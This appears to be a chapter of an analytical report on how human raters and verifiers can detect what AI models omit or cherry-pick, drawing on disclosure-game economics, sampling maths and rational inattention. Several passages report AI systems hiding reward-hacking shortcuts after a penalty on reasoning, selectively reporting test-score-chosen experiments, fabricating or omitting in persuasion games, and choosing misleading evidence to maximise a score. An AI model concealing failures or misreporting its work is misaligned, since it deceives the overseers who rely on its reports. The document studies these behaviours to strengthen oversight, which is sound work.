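In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had 324 people play almost exactly the five-grade game. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or not report it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Partners changed at random between rounds.

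Some participants kept the same role throughout and others switched at random. One of the groups that switched also received feedback after every round, including the secret number.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Switching roles, no feedback | Switching roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
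| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news and guessed well below 3, but they still guessed too high. Without feedback, senders did better by hiding a 2, because receivers answered silence with a guess of more than 2. Senders understood this, and those in the fixed-role group estimated afterwards that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Receivers underestimated how often senders had reported 2s and 3s.

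Only immediate feedback after every round brought receivers' guesses close to the truth. Several other plausible remedies failed. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers still lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Experience as a sender didn't make people noticeably better receivers. After the 45 rounds, some participants saw how often all the senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, but their guesses didn't improve significantly.

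The failure of the summary figures suggests that a developer may not be able to correct raters' beliefs with statistics. But to use those figures, participants had to calculate the average hidden number themselves. A developer can do the calculation and tell raters that, for example, only 13% of answers without a test result were correct. Raters would then have less to work out, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this approach.

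Companies also face less pressure to disclose when receivers are trusting. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can attract users with signs of trustworthiness and with sycophancy, instead of making outputs easier to verify. A company gains little by providing evidence if users don't penalise its absence.

### Vague answers and missing items

A sender that doesn't want to stay silent can be vague. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied this with 158 people who played 15 rounds of a game using secret numbers from 0 to 5. In one version, senders could report only the exact number or nothing. In the other, they could report any range that contained the number, so a sender with a 2 could truthfully say "between 2 and 5".

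Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could use ranges, compared with 51.5% when any disclosure had to be exact. Their most common message usually ran from the true number up to 5. A sophisticated receiver who hears "between 2 and 5" guesses 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". A naive receiver guesses 3.5, the middle of the range. Guesses clustered around these two readings, and Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

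Naive receivers made significantly smaller errors when senders had to be exact. Sophisticated receivers made slightly larger ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Across all receivers, exactness reduced the average error slightly but not significantly. The reduction was significant in the 70% of interactions in which senders used the strategy that theory predicts. Feedback training pushes a model towards whatever strategy is rewarded, so these interactions are probably the better guide to the rating of AI answers.

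Some organisations already require exact disclosure. According to Deversi and colleagues, the German product tester Stiftung Warentest doesn't let companies advertise a summary such as "very good" without the exact mark. A developer could similarly require "17 of 20 tests passed" instead of "passes the main tests" or "passes at least 15 tests".

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) found that people were no more suspicious of a partial disclosure than of silence. The experiment compared senders who had one secret number with senders who had two, and so could reveal one and hide the other. Senders with two numbers reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% for senders with one, because they expected receivers to be warier. But in both versions, receivers' guesses about a hidden number stayed close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers.

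This is less encouraging for AI than for people. The human senders disclosed more because they expected a penalty for withholding, but there was none. A model trained on raters' actual verdicts would learn that hiding the second number still worked, so a list of required disclosures also needs a rule for how raters should treat items left blank.

### What feedback raters could get

The receivers who learned from feedback saw the true number right after guessing. Raters usually can't get this kind of feedback, because a developer who already knew whether an answer was correct wouldn't need their verdict. Telling raters how their colleagues voted is a poor substitute, since the colleagues may also be too trusting when an answer leaves something out.

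A developer can, however, have raters judge expert-marked answers like those in the audit described earlier, and reveal the truth immediately after each verdict. Many of these answers should leave something out, because raters need practice in interpreting omissions. They may need only a small number of examples. In Jin and colleagues' feedback group, the average participant faced silence as a receiver only seven or eight times in the whole session, although participants also saw the results of rounds in which they were the sender. Real justifications are more varied than the five numbers in that experiment, so raters would probably need more examples. They would also need new ones whenever training changed what the model leaves out.

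### Language models in disclosure games

The receiver may also be an AI judge. In the tournaments run by Mahmud and colleagues, language models played both sender and receiver in recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew several facts and chose which to mention. The receiver could check some claims, up to a limit, but checking lowered its payoff. It then estimated all the facts, including those the sender had left out. Every claim slightly lowered the sender's payoff, and the sender was penalized if a reliable check exposed a lie.

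Among the five models tested, those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. A developer therefore can't assume that a model good at persuading will also be good at noticing what another model has left out. The senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on which claims the receiver could verify. A developer that makes fabrication harder should therefore expect more omission, and measure it too.

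Without retraining the receiver, Mahmud and colleagues raised its payoff across settings and opponents by summarising the most successful games as written advice and adding that advice to its prompt. Receivers in this game give estimates rather than approvals, so the results don't include a wrong-approval rate. The courtroom games of Cheng and colleagues can't supply one for this setting, because the receiver there eventually saw all the evidence and didn't have to interpret omissions.

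### Why punishing bad news removes it

Training can also remove disclosures that a model already makes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, measured by how often related terms appeared in its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, so the model doesn't seem to have taken fewer shortcuts. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which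 suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Admitting a shortcut lowers an AI system's reward and leaving it out doesn't, so training favours leaving it out. A sender in a disclosure game has the same incentive to withhold unfavourable information when the receiver doesn't treat silence as a bad sign. Raters can create this incentive if they mark down an answer that admits to two failed tests and approve one that doesn't mention tests.

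The comparison has limits. Written reasoning isn't hard evidence, because a model can omit steps it takes or describe steps it doesn't take. This run also had no receiver who might have grown suspicious when the admissions stopped, so it tests only the sender's side of unraveling. Finally, a sender in the standard game can't change the facts, but this model could have taken fewer shortcuts, which was the purpose of the penalty.

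Hidden failures need a penalty for the same reason as fabricated citations, but credit for admitting a failure can make that penalty smaller. Let V be the reward for an approved answer, A the credit for an admitted failure, F the penalty for a hidden one that someone catches, and c the chance of catching it. Admitting the failure pays when

A > (1 − c)V − cF

With V at 1 and c at 10%, giving an admitted failure half the reward of an approved answer lowers the necessary penalty from 9 to 4. But a model may learn to give up on hard tasks and collect the partial credit. A developer can reduce the need for both the credit and the penalty by catching more hidden failures.

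### A reporting form with a rule for blanks

Together, these findings support a fixed reporting form, which the developer writes before the model answers. For a program, the form might ask for the number of tests passed out of 20, the names of any that failed, and any untested requirements. Because the items are the same for every answer, the model can't report only the favorable ones. The entries should be exact numbers, and the developer's system should fill in as many as it can.

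The form should also state which checks were run, based on a log that the model can't edit, so that the rater can tell whether a result was withheld or never existed. In the earlier example with q = 0.5, 70 answers came without a result. For 50 of them no result existed, and 30 of those were correct. For the other 20, the model withheld an unfavourable result, and all 20 were wrong.

Suppose the rater gains 1 for approving a correct answer and loses 1 for approving a wrong one. Without the statement, a rational rater approves only the 30 answers with a favourable result and gains 30. With the statement, the rater also approves the 50 unchecked answers, 60% of which are correct, and gains 40. The wrong-approval rate rises from zero to 50%, but the 30 extra correct approvals outweigh the 20 wrong ones. A rater who requires more than a 60% chance that an answer is correct would still reject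 the unchecked answers.

The model mustn't be able to decide whether the check runs. If raters approve unchecked answers, a model that never runs the check gets all 100 answers approved, compared with 80 if it runs the check half the time. Training would therefore teach it to avoid checking. The developer's system should run the check wherever possible, and only that system should be able to mark an item as "not available".

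Any other blank should get a default verdict. The simplest is to count the missing item as failed, so that the result doesn't depend on whether each rater is suspicious enough. Software can apply this rule before the answer reaches a rater, and the training reward should follow it too. Otherwise the model can still be rewarded for an omission that raters would have rejected.

A default of rejection also helps when unraveling may not start. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, raters approve an answer if they think it is at least 75% likely to be correct, and the model can prove any correct answer. If raters approve answers without proof, the model gains nothing by proving them, and raters approve all the wrong answers too. If raters reject answers without proof, the model proves every correct answer, and raters reject only the wrong ones. Both outcomes are stable, and the default selects the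 second.

Before adopting a strict default, the developer should measure how many correct answers it would reject. In the Dye example, rejecting every answer without a result loses half the correct answers at q = 0.5 and a tenth at q = 0.9. If many correct answers lack an item for good reasons, sending the answers that lack it to a second rater with more time is a better default than rejecting them.

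The form will also change what the model learns. Errors may become more common in anything the form doesn't cover, so the developer should keep auditing whole answers and add items when new kinds of error appear. A penalty for blanks encourages the model to fill in every field, even when it has nothing true to put there, so the default should apply only to entries that the rater or the software can check.

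## Choosing what to check when only a few claims can be checked

A reporting form may have 40 entries when the rater has time to check only five. How much the rater learns from those checks depends on who picks the entries. If the model picks the ones that look best, all five can be genuine and the rater can still learn almost nothing.

### Why true evidence can mislead

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct. A correct program passes every test, and a wrong one passes any given test with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The rater draws three tests at random, and the program passes all three. A wrong program would do so with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so the posterior is

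0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.216) = 0.82

Now suppose the model runs ten tests itself, and the answer has room for three results. A correct program can always show three passes. A wrong one can show them too unless it passes fewer than three of the ten tests, which happens only about 1% of the time. The posterior is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.50

The table adds two cases in which the answer has room for more results.

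| What the rater sees | Chance that a wrong program can show it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes on tests the rater drew at random | 22% | 82% |
| Three passes the model picked from ten runs | 99% | 50% |
| Eight passes the model picked from ten runs | 17% | 86% |
| Ten passes from ten runs | 0.6% | 99% |

A rater with a 75% threshold who mistakes the three runs the model selected for a random sample approves 99% of wrong programs. The results of all ten runs would have exposed nearly all of these programs, but the model did not report the failed tests.

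Selected evidence can be better than random evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) compared an evaluator who sees random measurements with one who sees the same number of measurements, chosen as the highest from a larger batch. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, an evaluator who knows the batch size does better with the selected measurements. The highest of ten normal draws has a standard deviation 0.59 times that of a single draw, so it is more precise once the evaluator subtracts the expected boost from selection. With exponential errors, which are occasionally very large, the ratio is 1.24, and selection hurts the evaluator. Selection also hurts in the testing example, because correct programs pass every test and extra runs only help incorrect ones.

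Many people don't correct for how the evidence they see was selected. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Enke in which people estimated a quantity from several signals. Most either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it fully. In another experiment, reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants who played researchers behaved as the theory predicted and always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, but those who played evaluators departed significantly from the theory.

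Some automated research systems use test scores to select results, though they shouldn't, because those scores are supposed to give an independent final measure. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had two such systems choose the best of five experiments, then reversed the experiments' test scores without changing their training and validation scores. After the reversal, one system chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from 0%, and the other chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

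An AI auditor given only the finished paper caught 32% of the projects with this kind of selective reporting. When it was also given the logs and code, it caught 67%, with about as many false alarms. The systems date from 2025, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily remove the problem, which arises because the selection step has access to the test scores.

### A listener who can check one thing

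A rater who lets the model choose the evidence can still set a standard for it. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out the best standard for a listener who can check only one aspect of a case, such as a hiring manager with time to call one of a candidate's two previous employers. The speaker knows both aspects, can say anything, and always wants the listener to accept. The listener chooses a rule for what to check and when to accept, aiming to make as few wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as possible.

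In their main example, a case has two independent qualities, x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Accepting is right when x + y is at least 1. The best rule is to accept whenever the speaker can show one quality of at least 2/3. It makes mistakes in three kinds of case:

- Both qualities are below 2/3 but add up to at least 1, so the listener rejects a good case.
- x is at least 2/3, but y is too low for the sum to reach 1, so the listener accepts a bad case.
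- y is at least 2/3, but x is too low, so the listener again accepts a bad case.

On a square with x and y as its sides, each kind fills a right triangle with two sides of 1/3 and an area of 1/18. The total error is 3/18, or 1/6. With a standard of z instead of 2/3 (and z at least 1/2), the error would be

(2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)²

which is lowest at z = 2/3.

The listener approves 22% of bad cases (2/18 divided by 1/2, since half of all cases are bad) and rejects 11% of good ones. If a wrong approval counted three times as much as a wrong rejection, the best standard of this type would be 4/5. The listener would then approve 8% of bad cases and reject 36% of good ones.

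No other rule can do better than 1/6, as three cases show: a good one with qualities (0.6, 0.6) and two bad ones with (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). If the listener accepts the good case after checking x, a speaker with (0.6, 0.3) can make the same claim and pass. If the listener accepts it after checking y, a speaker with (0.3, 0.6) can do the same. Rejecting the good case is also a mistake. Choosing the check at random only divides the risk between the two bad cases, so the chances of a mistake in the three cases always add up to at least 1.

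Glazer and Rubinstein show that trios like this one can fill half the square without overlapping. Within that half, the average chance of a mistake is at least 1/3, so the total error is at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. They also prove that the listener doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, because the speaker has a best strategy that makes following the rule the listener's best choice.

### When a random check does better

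The listener could instead ask for both qualities, check one at random and accept if the claim about it is true. A speaker with a bad case would then exaggerate one quality and be accepted half the time. Half of all cases are bad, so the listener would be wrong in 1/4 of all cases. The nominated check does better here because few bad cases have a quality of 2/3 or more. In the testing example, by contrast, nearly every wrong program has three passes to show.

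Random checks do better in some cases where no single item is convincing enough. Suppose an answer cites three sources, each equally likely to support it or not, and is acceptable if at least two do. If the rater can check only one source, any rule without randomness makes mistakes in at least two of the eight possible combinations, an error rate of at least 25%. If the model instead names two sources as supporting and the rater checks one of them at random, the rater makes mistakes only in the three combinations with a single supporting source. The rater wrongly accepts these answers half the time, so the error rate is 1.5/8, or about 19%.

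In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer claims that two testimonies contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. One testimony alone reveals nothing about whether they do. If each testimony has ten equally likely versions, the judge errs 5% of the time by choosing at random which one to check, and 9% of the time under the best rule without randomness.

For two qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that randomness isn't needed if a higher quality never makes a case worse and the average of any two bad cases is also bad. Outside these conditions, random checks may do better. Real answers have many more than two aspects, which can make the best rule hard to compute. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) describes a proof by Sher that this type of problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

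### How many random checks are enough

It is much easier to calculate what random checks will catch. If m of an answer's n claims are false and the rater checks k different claims at random, then

P(catching at least one false claim) = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take an answer with 40 claims, two of them false, and a rater who checks five. The rater misses both only if they are among the 35 unchecked claims, which has probability (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 76%. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 24%.

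| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of catching one or more of 2 false claims | Chance of catching one or more of 10 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 78% |
| 12 | 52% | 98% |
| 20 | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 31 | 95% | 100% |

A few random checks will usually expose a careless answer but often miss a single serious error in a careful one. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how confident a rater should be that an answer is entirely true when every check succeeds. They assume that half of all answers are entirely true and the rest contain two false claims. If the rater checks five claims and finds no errors, the probability that the whole answer is true is 82% for a ten-claim answer but only 53% for one with 80 claims. To reach 80%, the rater has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. Simulations with labelled claims matched the formula, but they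 assumed a checker who never makes mistakes.

Raters make mistakes, so each extra check gives a correct answer another chance to be wrongly rejected. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include this in their model of a person questioning an AI. If a rater wrongly faults 2% of true claims and rejects an answer after any failed check, an entirely correct answer has a 53% chance of passing 31 checks. Rechecking each claim that fails would prevent many of these rejections.

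Random checks are more useful for judging a model's overall behaviour, because the developer can spread them over many answers. If a share f of a large number of items is faulty, k random checks find at least one faulty item with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses this formula to plan audits of whether people still understand research done with AI. With 17 audits, the chance of finding at least one failure is 99% if the failure rate is 25%, but only 58% if the rate is 5%.

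### Who should choose the checks

| Who chooses | What a successful check reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The answer has at least this much support | Tells the rater little if wrong answers can offer the same support |
| The rater | The claims that looked doubtful to the rater are true | Takes expertise, and training can exploit the rater's habits |
| A random draw | How common false claims are, after enough draws | Spends many checks on trivial or obviously true claims |
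| A second system | The claims it considers riskiest are true | Takes computing and misses errors the system doesn't recognise |

Letting the model choose what to check takes little effort but can lead to many wrong verdicts. In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026), a fixed program tested whether a set of candidate equations could explain simulated data. Its only input from the data was a numerical summary, which an agent could choose from twelve permitted ones. Picking the summary with the highest score led to 1,500 wrong verdicts in 1,800 cases. Always using the same detailed summary led to 41, and requiring four preset summaries to agree led to 3. Both safeguards left more than 300 cases undecided.

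The score favoured emphatic rejections, so the figure of 1,500 shows how badly one scoring rule can fail, not how often agents mislead. In the same study, however, language models also followed the score. Claude Opus 4.8 picked summaries that led to wrong verdicts in 2 of 180 cases when told to be accurate, and in 174 when told to maximise the score. In separate prompts, it usually ranked the most harmful summary as the least trustworthy, so an inability to recognise poor evidence doesn't seem to explain its choices.

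A rater who chooses the checks can use expert knowledge and follow up anything suspicious. But feedback training can favour programs that pass raters' tests, whether or not the programs are correct, so raters' checks are less useful if they are predictable. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes unpredictability part of a scheme for verifying the computations behind AI training and use. If a customer rechecks a random 10% of the blocks of computation and the provider has tampered with 20 of them, the chance of missing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. To keep the checks unpredictable, the model should submit its whole answer before anyone decides which claims to check.

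A second system can direct the rater's limited time to the claims most likely to be wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs with nine figures, one of them wrong. With one lookup, the model found the wrong figure 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random lookup. It found the wrong figure 48% of the time with three lookups and every time with nine. There were only 25 briefs for each number of lookups, so the percentages are rough.

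The developer should set the number of checks, because a reviewer may decide not to check at all. In another part of Lijo's experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the reviewer was told the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 12 briefs with errors got through. No briefs with errors got through when the reviewer knew the true rate.

The second system can also take into account how much each claim matters. *DeepFact* (2026) samples claims from long research reports by their importance and their risk of being wrong, as estimated by an automatic checker. One example allocation takes 40% of the sample from the most important claims and none from the least important.

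Checking only flagged claims can greatly increase the chance of finding an error. Suppose a system flags 10 of the 40 claims, and each of the two false claims has an 80% chance of being among them. Five random checks within the flagged group catch at least one false claim 66% of the time, compared with 24% for five checks across the whole answer. But if training leads the model to write false claims that the system never flags, checks within the flagged group will miss all of them.

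The developer should therefore reserve some random checks for claims that the system didn't flag. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar design for checking records of AI agents' work. Rule violations were rare, so a purely random sample would have contained few of them. For each benchmark, human reviewers instead aimed to examine 25 records that an automated scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. Even then, they struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many the scanner caught were imprecise.

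If the developer records each claim's chance of being checked, it can also use the results to estimate how many errors the system fails to flag. Suppose raters check 80% of flagged claims and 10% of the others, and find 40 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. The estimated totals are 40/0.8 = 50 and 3/0.1 = 30, so the system failed to flag about 30 of 80 errors. This estimate is rough because raters found only three errors in the unflagged group, but checking only flagged claims would have given no estimate.

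Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, use a similar correction for AI research agents. An agent can cite every document accurately and still give a one-sided report, because its early findings influence what it reads next. Xiao and colleagues combined the recorded chance of reading each document with predictions for the unread ones. Measured against the full set of documents, this cut the average error in the estimated balance of evidence by 60% for one public agent but by only 9% on a set of medical questions. The method needs a fixed set of documents and a record of the agent's selection probabilities, which a rater who sees only the finished report doesn't have.

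## Setting the time allowed for each judgment

Opening a source or rerunning a test takes time that a rater could spend on the next answer. Economists model this trade-off as rational inattention, in which a receiver decides how closely to study information by weighing better decisions against the attention required. Christopher Sims developed the idea in work published in 2003, and others have since combined it with Bayesian persuasion. The combined model predicts which answers raters will leave unread and how a sender will respond.

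### How much a rater will read

The standard version measures uncertainty by entropy. If a rater gives an answer a probability p of being correct, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and zero at certainty. Reading costs the rater an amount proportional to the expected fall in entropy, and λ is the price of attention:

cost = λ × [H(prior) − average H(posterior)]

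Matysková (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, solves the case in which the rater gains 1 by approving a correct answer, loses 1 by approving a wrong one, and gets 0 by rejecting. If the rater reads at all, the best plan leads either to a low posterior, l, at which the rater rejects, or to a high posterior, h, at which the rater approves.

Concavification finds them, this time with the rater's own payoff on the graph. At a posterior q, the height of the curve is λH(q) if the rater rejects and 2q − 1 + λH(q) if the rater approves. The best straight line touches the curve at l and h, so the curve has the same slope at both points. The slope of H at q is ln((1 − q)/q), which gives

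λ ln((1 − l)/l) = 2 + λ ln((1 − h)/h)

The gain and the loss are equal, so l and h are equally far from one half, and h = 1 − l. The equation then reduces to ln((1 − l)/l) = 1/λ. With x = e^(1/λ),

l = 1/(1 + x) and h = x/(1 + x)

At λ = 1, the rater stops reading when their belief reaches 27% or 73%. At λ = 0.5, attention carries a smaller penalty, so the rater keeps reading until 12% or 88%. A rater whose prior is already below l rejects without reading, and one whose prior is above h approves without reading, because more certainty isn't worth the attention it would take.

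Posteriors average to the prior, so a rater who reads the justification approves a share (p − l)/(h − l) of answers. A share 1 − h of the approved answers is wrong. The table assumes that the justification contains everything needed to settle the question.

| Prior | Correct answers approved, λ = 1 | Wrong answers approved, λ = 1 | Correct answers approved, λ = 0.5 | Wrong answers approved, λ = 0.5 |
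|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 13% | 81% | 7% |
| 60% | 87% | 48% | 93% | 19% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a prior of 90%, the rater reads nothing until λ falls below 0.46. The rater still approves 74% of wrong answers at λ = 0.4, but only 16% at λ = 0.25.

Raising the stakes works too. With a gain G and a loss L, the two posteriors satisfy

h/l = e^(G/λ) and (1 − l)/(1 − h) = e^(L/λ)

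If a rater with λ = 1 loses 3 instead of 1 for a wrong approval, the rater reads whenever the prior is between 36% and 97%. At a prior of 90%, this rater approves 28% of wrong answers instead of all of them. But the rater has to bear that loss personally, for example through a bonus that depends on expert-marked answers.

### A time limit and a price of attention

Raters behave differently under a time limit than when they can save attention for other uses. If a rater has a fixed amount of attention for each answer and no other use for it, the rater will use all of it, even on an answer that is probably right. Suppose the rater with λ = 1 had to spend as much attention on an answer with a prior of 90% as they would choose to spend at a prior of 50%. The wrong-approval rate would be 53%. If the rater could save the attention instead, they would spend none and approve every wrong answer.

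Annotation work usually imposes both a time limit and a cost for each minute used. Raters can stop before a limit such as the three or ten minutes in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and if they earn a fee per verdict, stopping sooner lets them start on the next one. At 50 cents for a verdict that takes two minutes, each extra minute of reading costs the rater 25 cents. If such a scheme doubles λ from 0.5 to 1, wrong approvals at a prior of 60% rise from 19% to 48%. Hourly pay reduces this pressure unless raters must also meet an hourly quota of verdicts.

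If pay doesn't depend on accuracy, the monetary parts of G and L are zero, and the model predicts that a purely self-interested rater won't read. Any reason to read then has to come from conscientiousness or fear of losing the job. Some of Google's chatbot raters were reportedly allowed three minutes, but that figure doesn't show how much of the time they used or how their pay affected it. A developer needs to record how long its raters actually take.

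### Why a sender may tell an inattentive rater more

In the calculations so far, the rater had access to everything. A sender that wants approval will withhold some information, but it also has to make the justification worth reading.

In Dall'Ara's (2024) *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the attention cost comes from the receiver's effort. More effort makes the receiver more likely to take in the message, but the cost is the same whether or not the message turns out to be useful.

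In the earlier case of 30 correct and 70 wrong answers, the rater gains 1 for each correct answer approved and loses 1 for each wrong one. When reading is free, the sender's best policy leaves the rater with a net gain of zero, because 30 wrong approvals cancel out the 30 correct ones. If reading lowers the rater's payoff by 0.1 per answer, or 10 in total, the rater won't read justifications under that policy and will reject every answer. To get any answers approved, the sender has to leave the rater a gain of at least 10 before reading is counted, so it can attach clean solutions to at most 20 wrong answers. The wrong-approval rate falls from 43% to 29%. If reading lowers the payoff by 0.2 per answer, the rate falls to 14%, and above 0.3 the rater never reads.

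The effort of reading cancels out the rater's gain, but the developer still benefits because it gets better verdicts without doing the reading.

Because reading takes effort, a rater can credibly threaten to ignore weak justifications. If reading were effortless, the threat would be empty, since a rational rater would lose nothing by looking. The effort therefore serves as a commitment device, but it disciplines the sender only if the rater rejects unread answers. At a prior of 60%, the rater would approve them, so the sender does best by revealing nothing. Rejecting incomplete answers by default, or increasing the rater's loss from wrong approvals, can restore the pressure on the sender.

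*Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021) lets the receiver read only part of what the sender provides, by choosing any less informative version of it. The next table applies this model to a prior of 40%, with the entropy cost and a gain and a loss of 1 each. The last column compares the sender's best policy with full disclosure to the same rater.

| Price of attention λ | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gain from verdicts per 100 answers | Wrong answers approved under full disclosure |
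|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free) | 100% | 67% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 54% | 5.5 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 36% | 8.4 | 7% |
| 1 | 51% | 23% | 6.6 | 13% |

The sender wins fewer approvals as attention takes more effort, which agrees with the general result in *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the model. The verdicts are best when attention takes an intermediate amount of effort. Matysková and Montes (2021) explain why in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*. When attention takes little effort, the receiver will process almost anything, however little it is worth, so the sender provides very little of use.

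Making a justification take less effort to read always helps raters if the justification is complete. But if the model can adapt what it includes, the same change can leave raters with worse material to read. A developer that gives raters more time should therefore also specify what the justification must contain. The model can also raise λ, the effort of attention, by writing at length or obscurely.

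Wei's result also requires raters to know how much a justification is worth before they decide whether to read it closely. Raters who overestimate its value will read weak justifications, so the sender has no reason to improve them.

### When raters differ in strictness and patience

A sender usually can't tell how strict or hurried a particular rater is. In Dall'Ara's model, each receiver privately knows their approval threshold and how much effort attention takes them, and quality can take many values. If the thresholds cluster around a single peak, the sender can do best by revealing low quality exactly and lumping all high quality together. On a ten-point scale, raters might see the exact grade of any answer below 6, but only "6 or better" for the rest. The sender can then pass off a 6 as having the average quality of all answers graded 6 or better.

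When attention takes a little effort, the sender raises the cutoff and reveals more than it would if attention took no effort. Dall'Ara also proves that the sender gains nothing in this setting by asking raters about their thresholds and patience and offering each a different report, because one common report would produce the same choices.

Among raters who find reading equally demanding, a rater reads only if their threshold for approval is close to the average quality they expect. Very lenient raters approve and very strict raters reject without reading.

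### Simple messages and detailed ones

In Wei's model, the receiver spends effort to learn whether the answer is right. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), the receiver spends effort to take in the message itself, including any detail irrelevant to the decision. This model suits justifications that are hard to read. The receiver makes mistakes even when the message is accurate, and the sender can influence which mistakes.

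If the two parties want the same decisions, simple messages reduce mistakes. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, describes the best policy as giving a definite recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full information when it isn't. The audience then focuses on the unclear cases. Under full disclosure, some of its attention would go to differences between obviously good cases, even though those differences don't affect the choice.

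A sender that only wants approval does better with detailed messages that exploit inattention. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, find that such a sender may distract the receiver with detail about cases where the two disagree on the right action. For example, a sender might describe each faulty program's defects at length so that a tired rater confuses serious defects with harmless ones, whereas a bare "fail" would be harder to miss. Exact figures on a reporting form still help to prevent vagueness, but the form should start with the few that decide the verdict.

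With only two states, such as correct and wrong, the receiver has no degrees of wrongness to distinguish. Bloedel and Segal find that in this case the sender reveals more than it would to a fully attentive receiver, to attract attention. A bare recommendation is enough in standard Bayesian persuasion, but not here, because the receiver would sometimes ignore it.

How much a developer should disclose to help its raters can depend on whether their attention has a fixed limit or takes effort they would rather avoid. Bloedel and Segal show that if the sender and receiver share the same aims and the receiver has a fixed capacity for attention, full disclosure is always best, because the receiver can ignore whatever isn't useful. If attention instead takes effort, full disclosure is still best with two possible states, but with three or more, withholding some information can be better.

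*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) illustrates this with a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain. The teacher cares only about the score, while the student also dislikes studying. When that dislike is moderate, the teacher gets better results by presenting some of the true or false statements as uncertain. The student then has fewer distinctions to learn and learns them more thoroughly. Similarly, a developer that asks raters to separate minor from dangerous errors may get better verdicts from a form that leaves out some accurate detail.

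Competition between senders can remove the incentive to withhold information. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2019) study a receiver who must choose one of two senders, much as a rater chooses between two answers. If studying a sender takes enough effort, the receiver wants to study only one. A sender that withholds information gains nothing, because the receiver can study the other one instead and choose just as well. The receiver therefore gets as much information as if she controlled both senders. This outcome isn't an equilibrium when studying a sender takes very little or no effort.

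The result concerns which answer is better, so it doesn't help when both are wrong. It also requires the senders' qualities to be independent, which is doubtful when the same model gave both answers to the same question.

### Raters who can investigate for themselves

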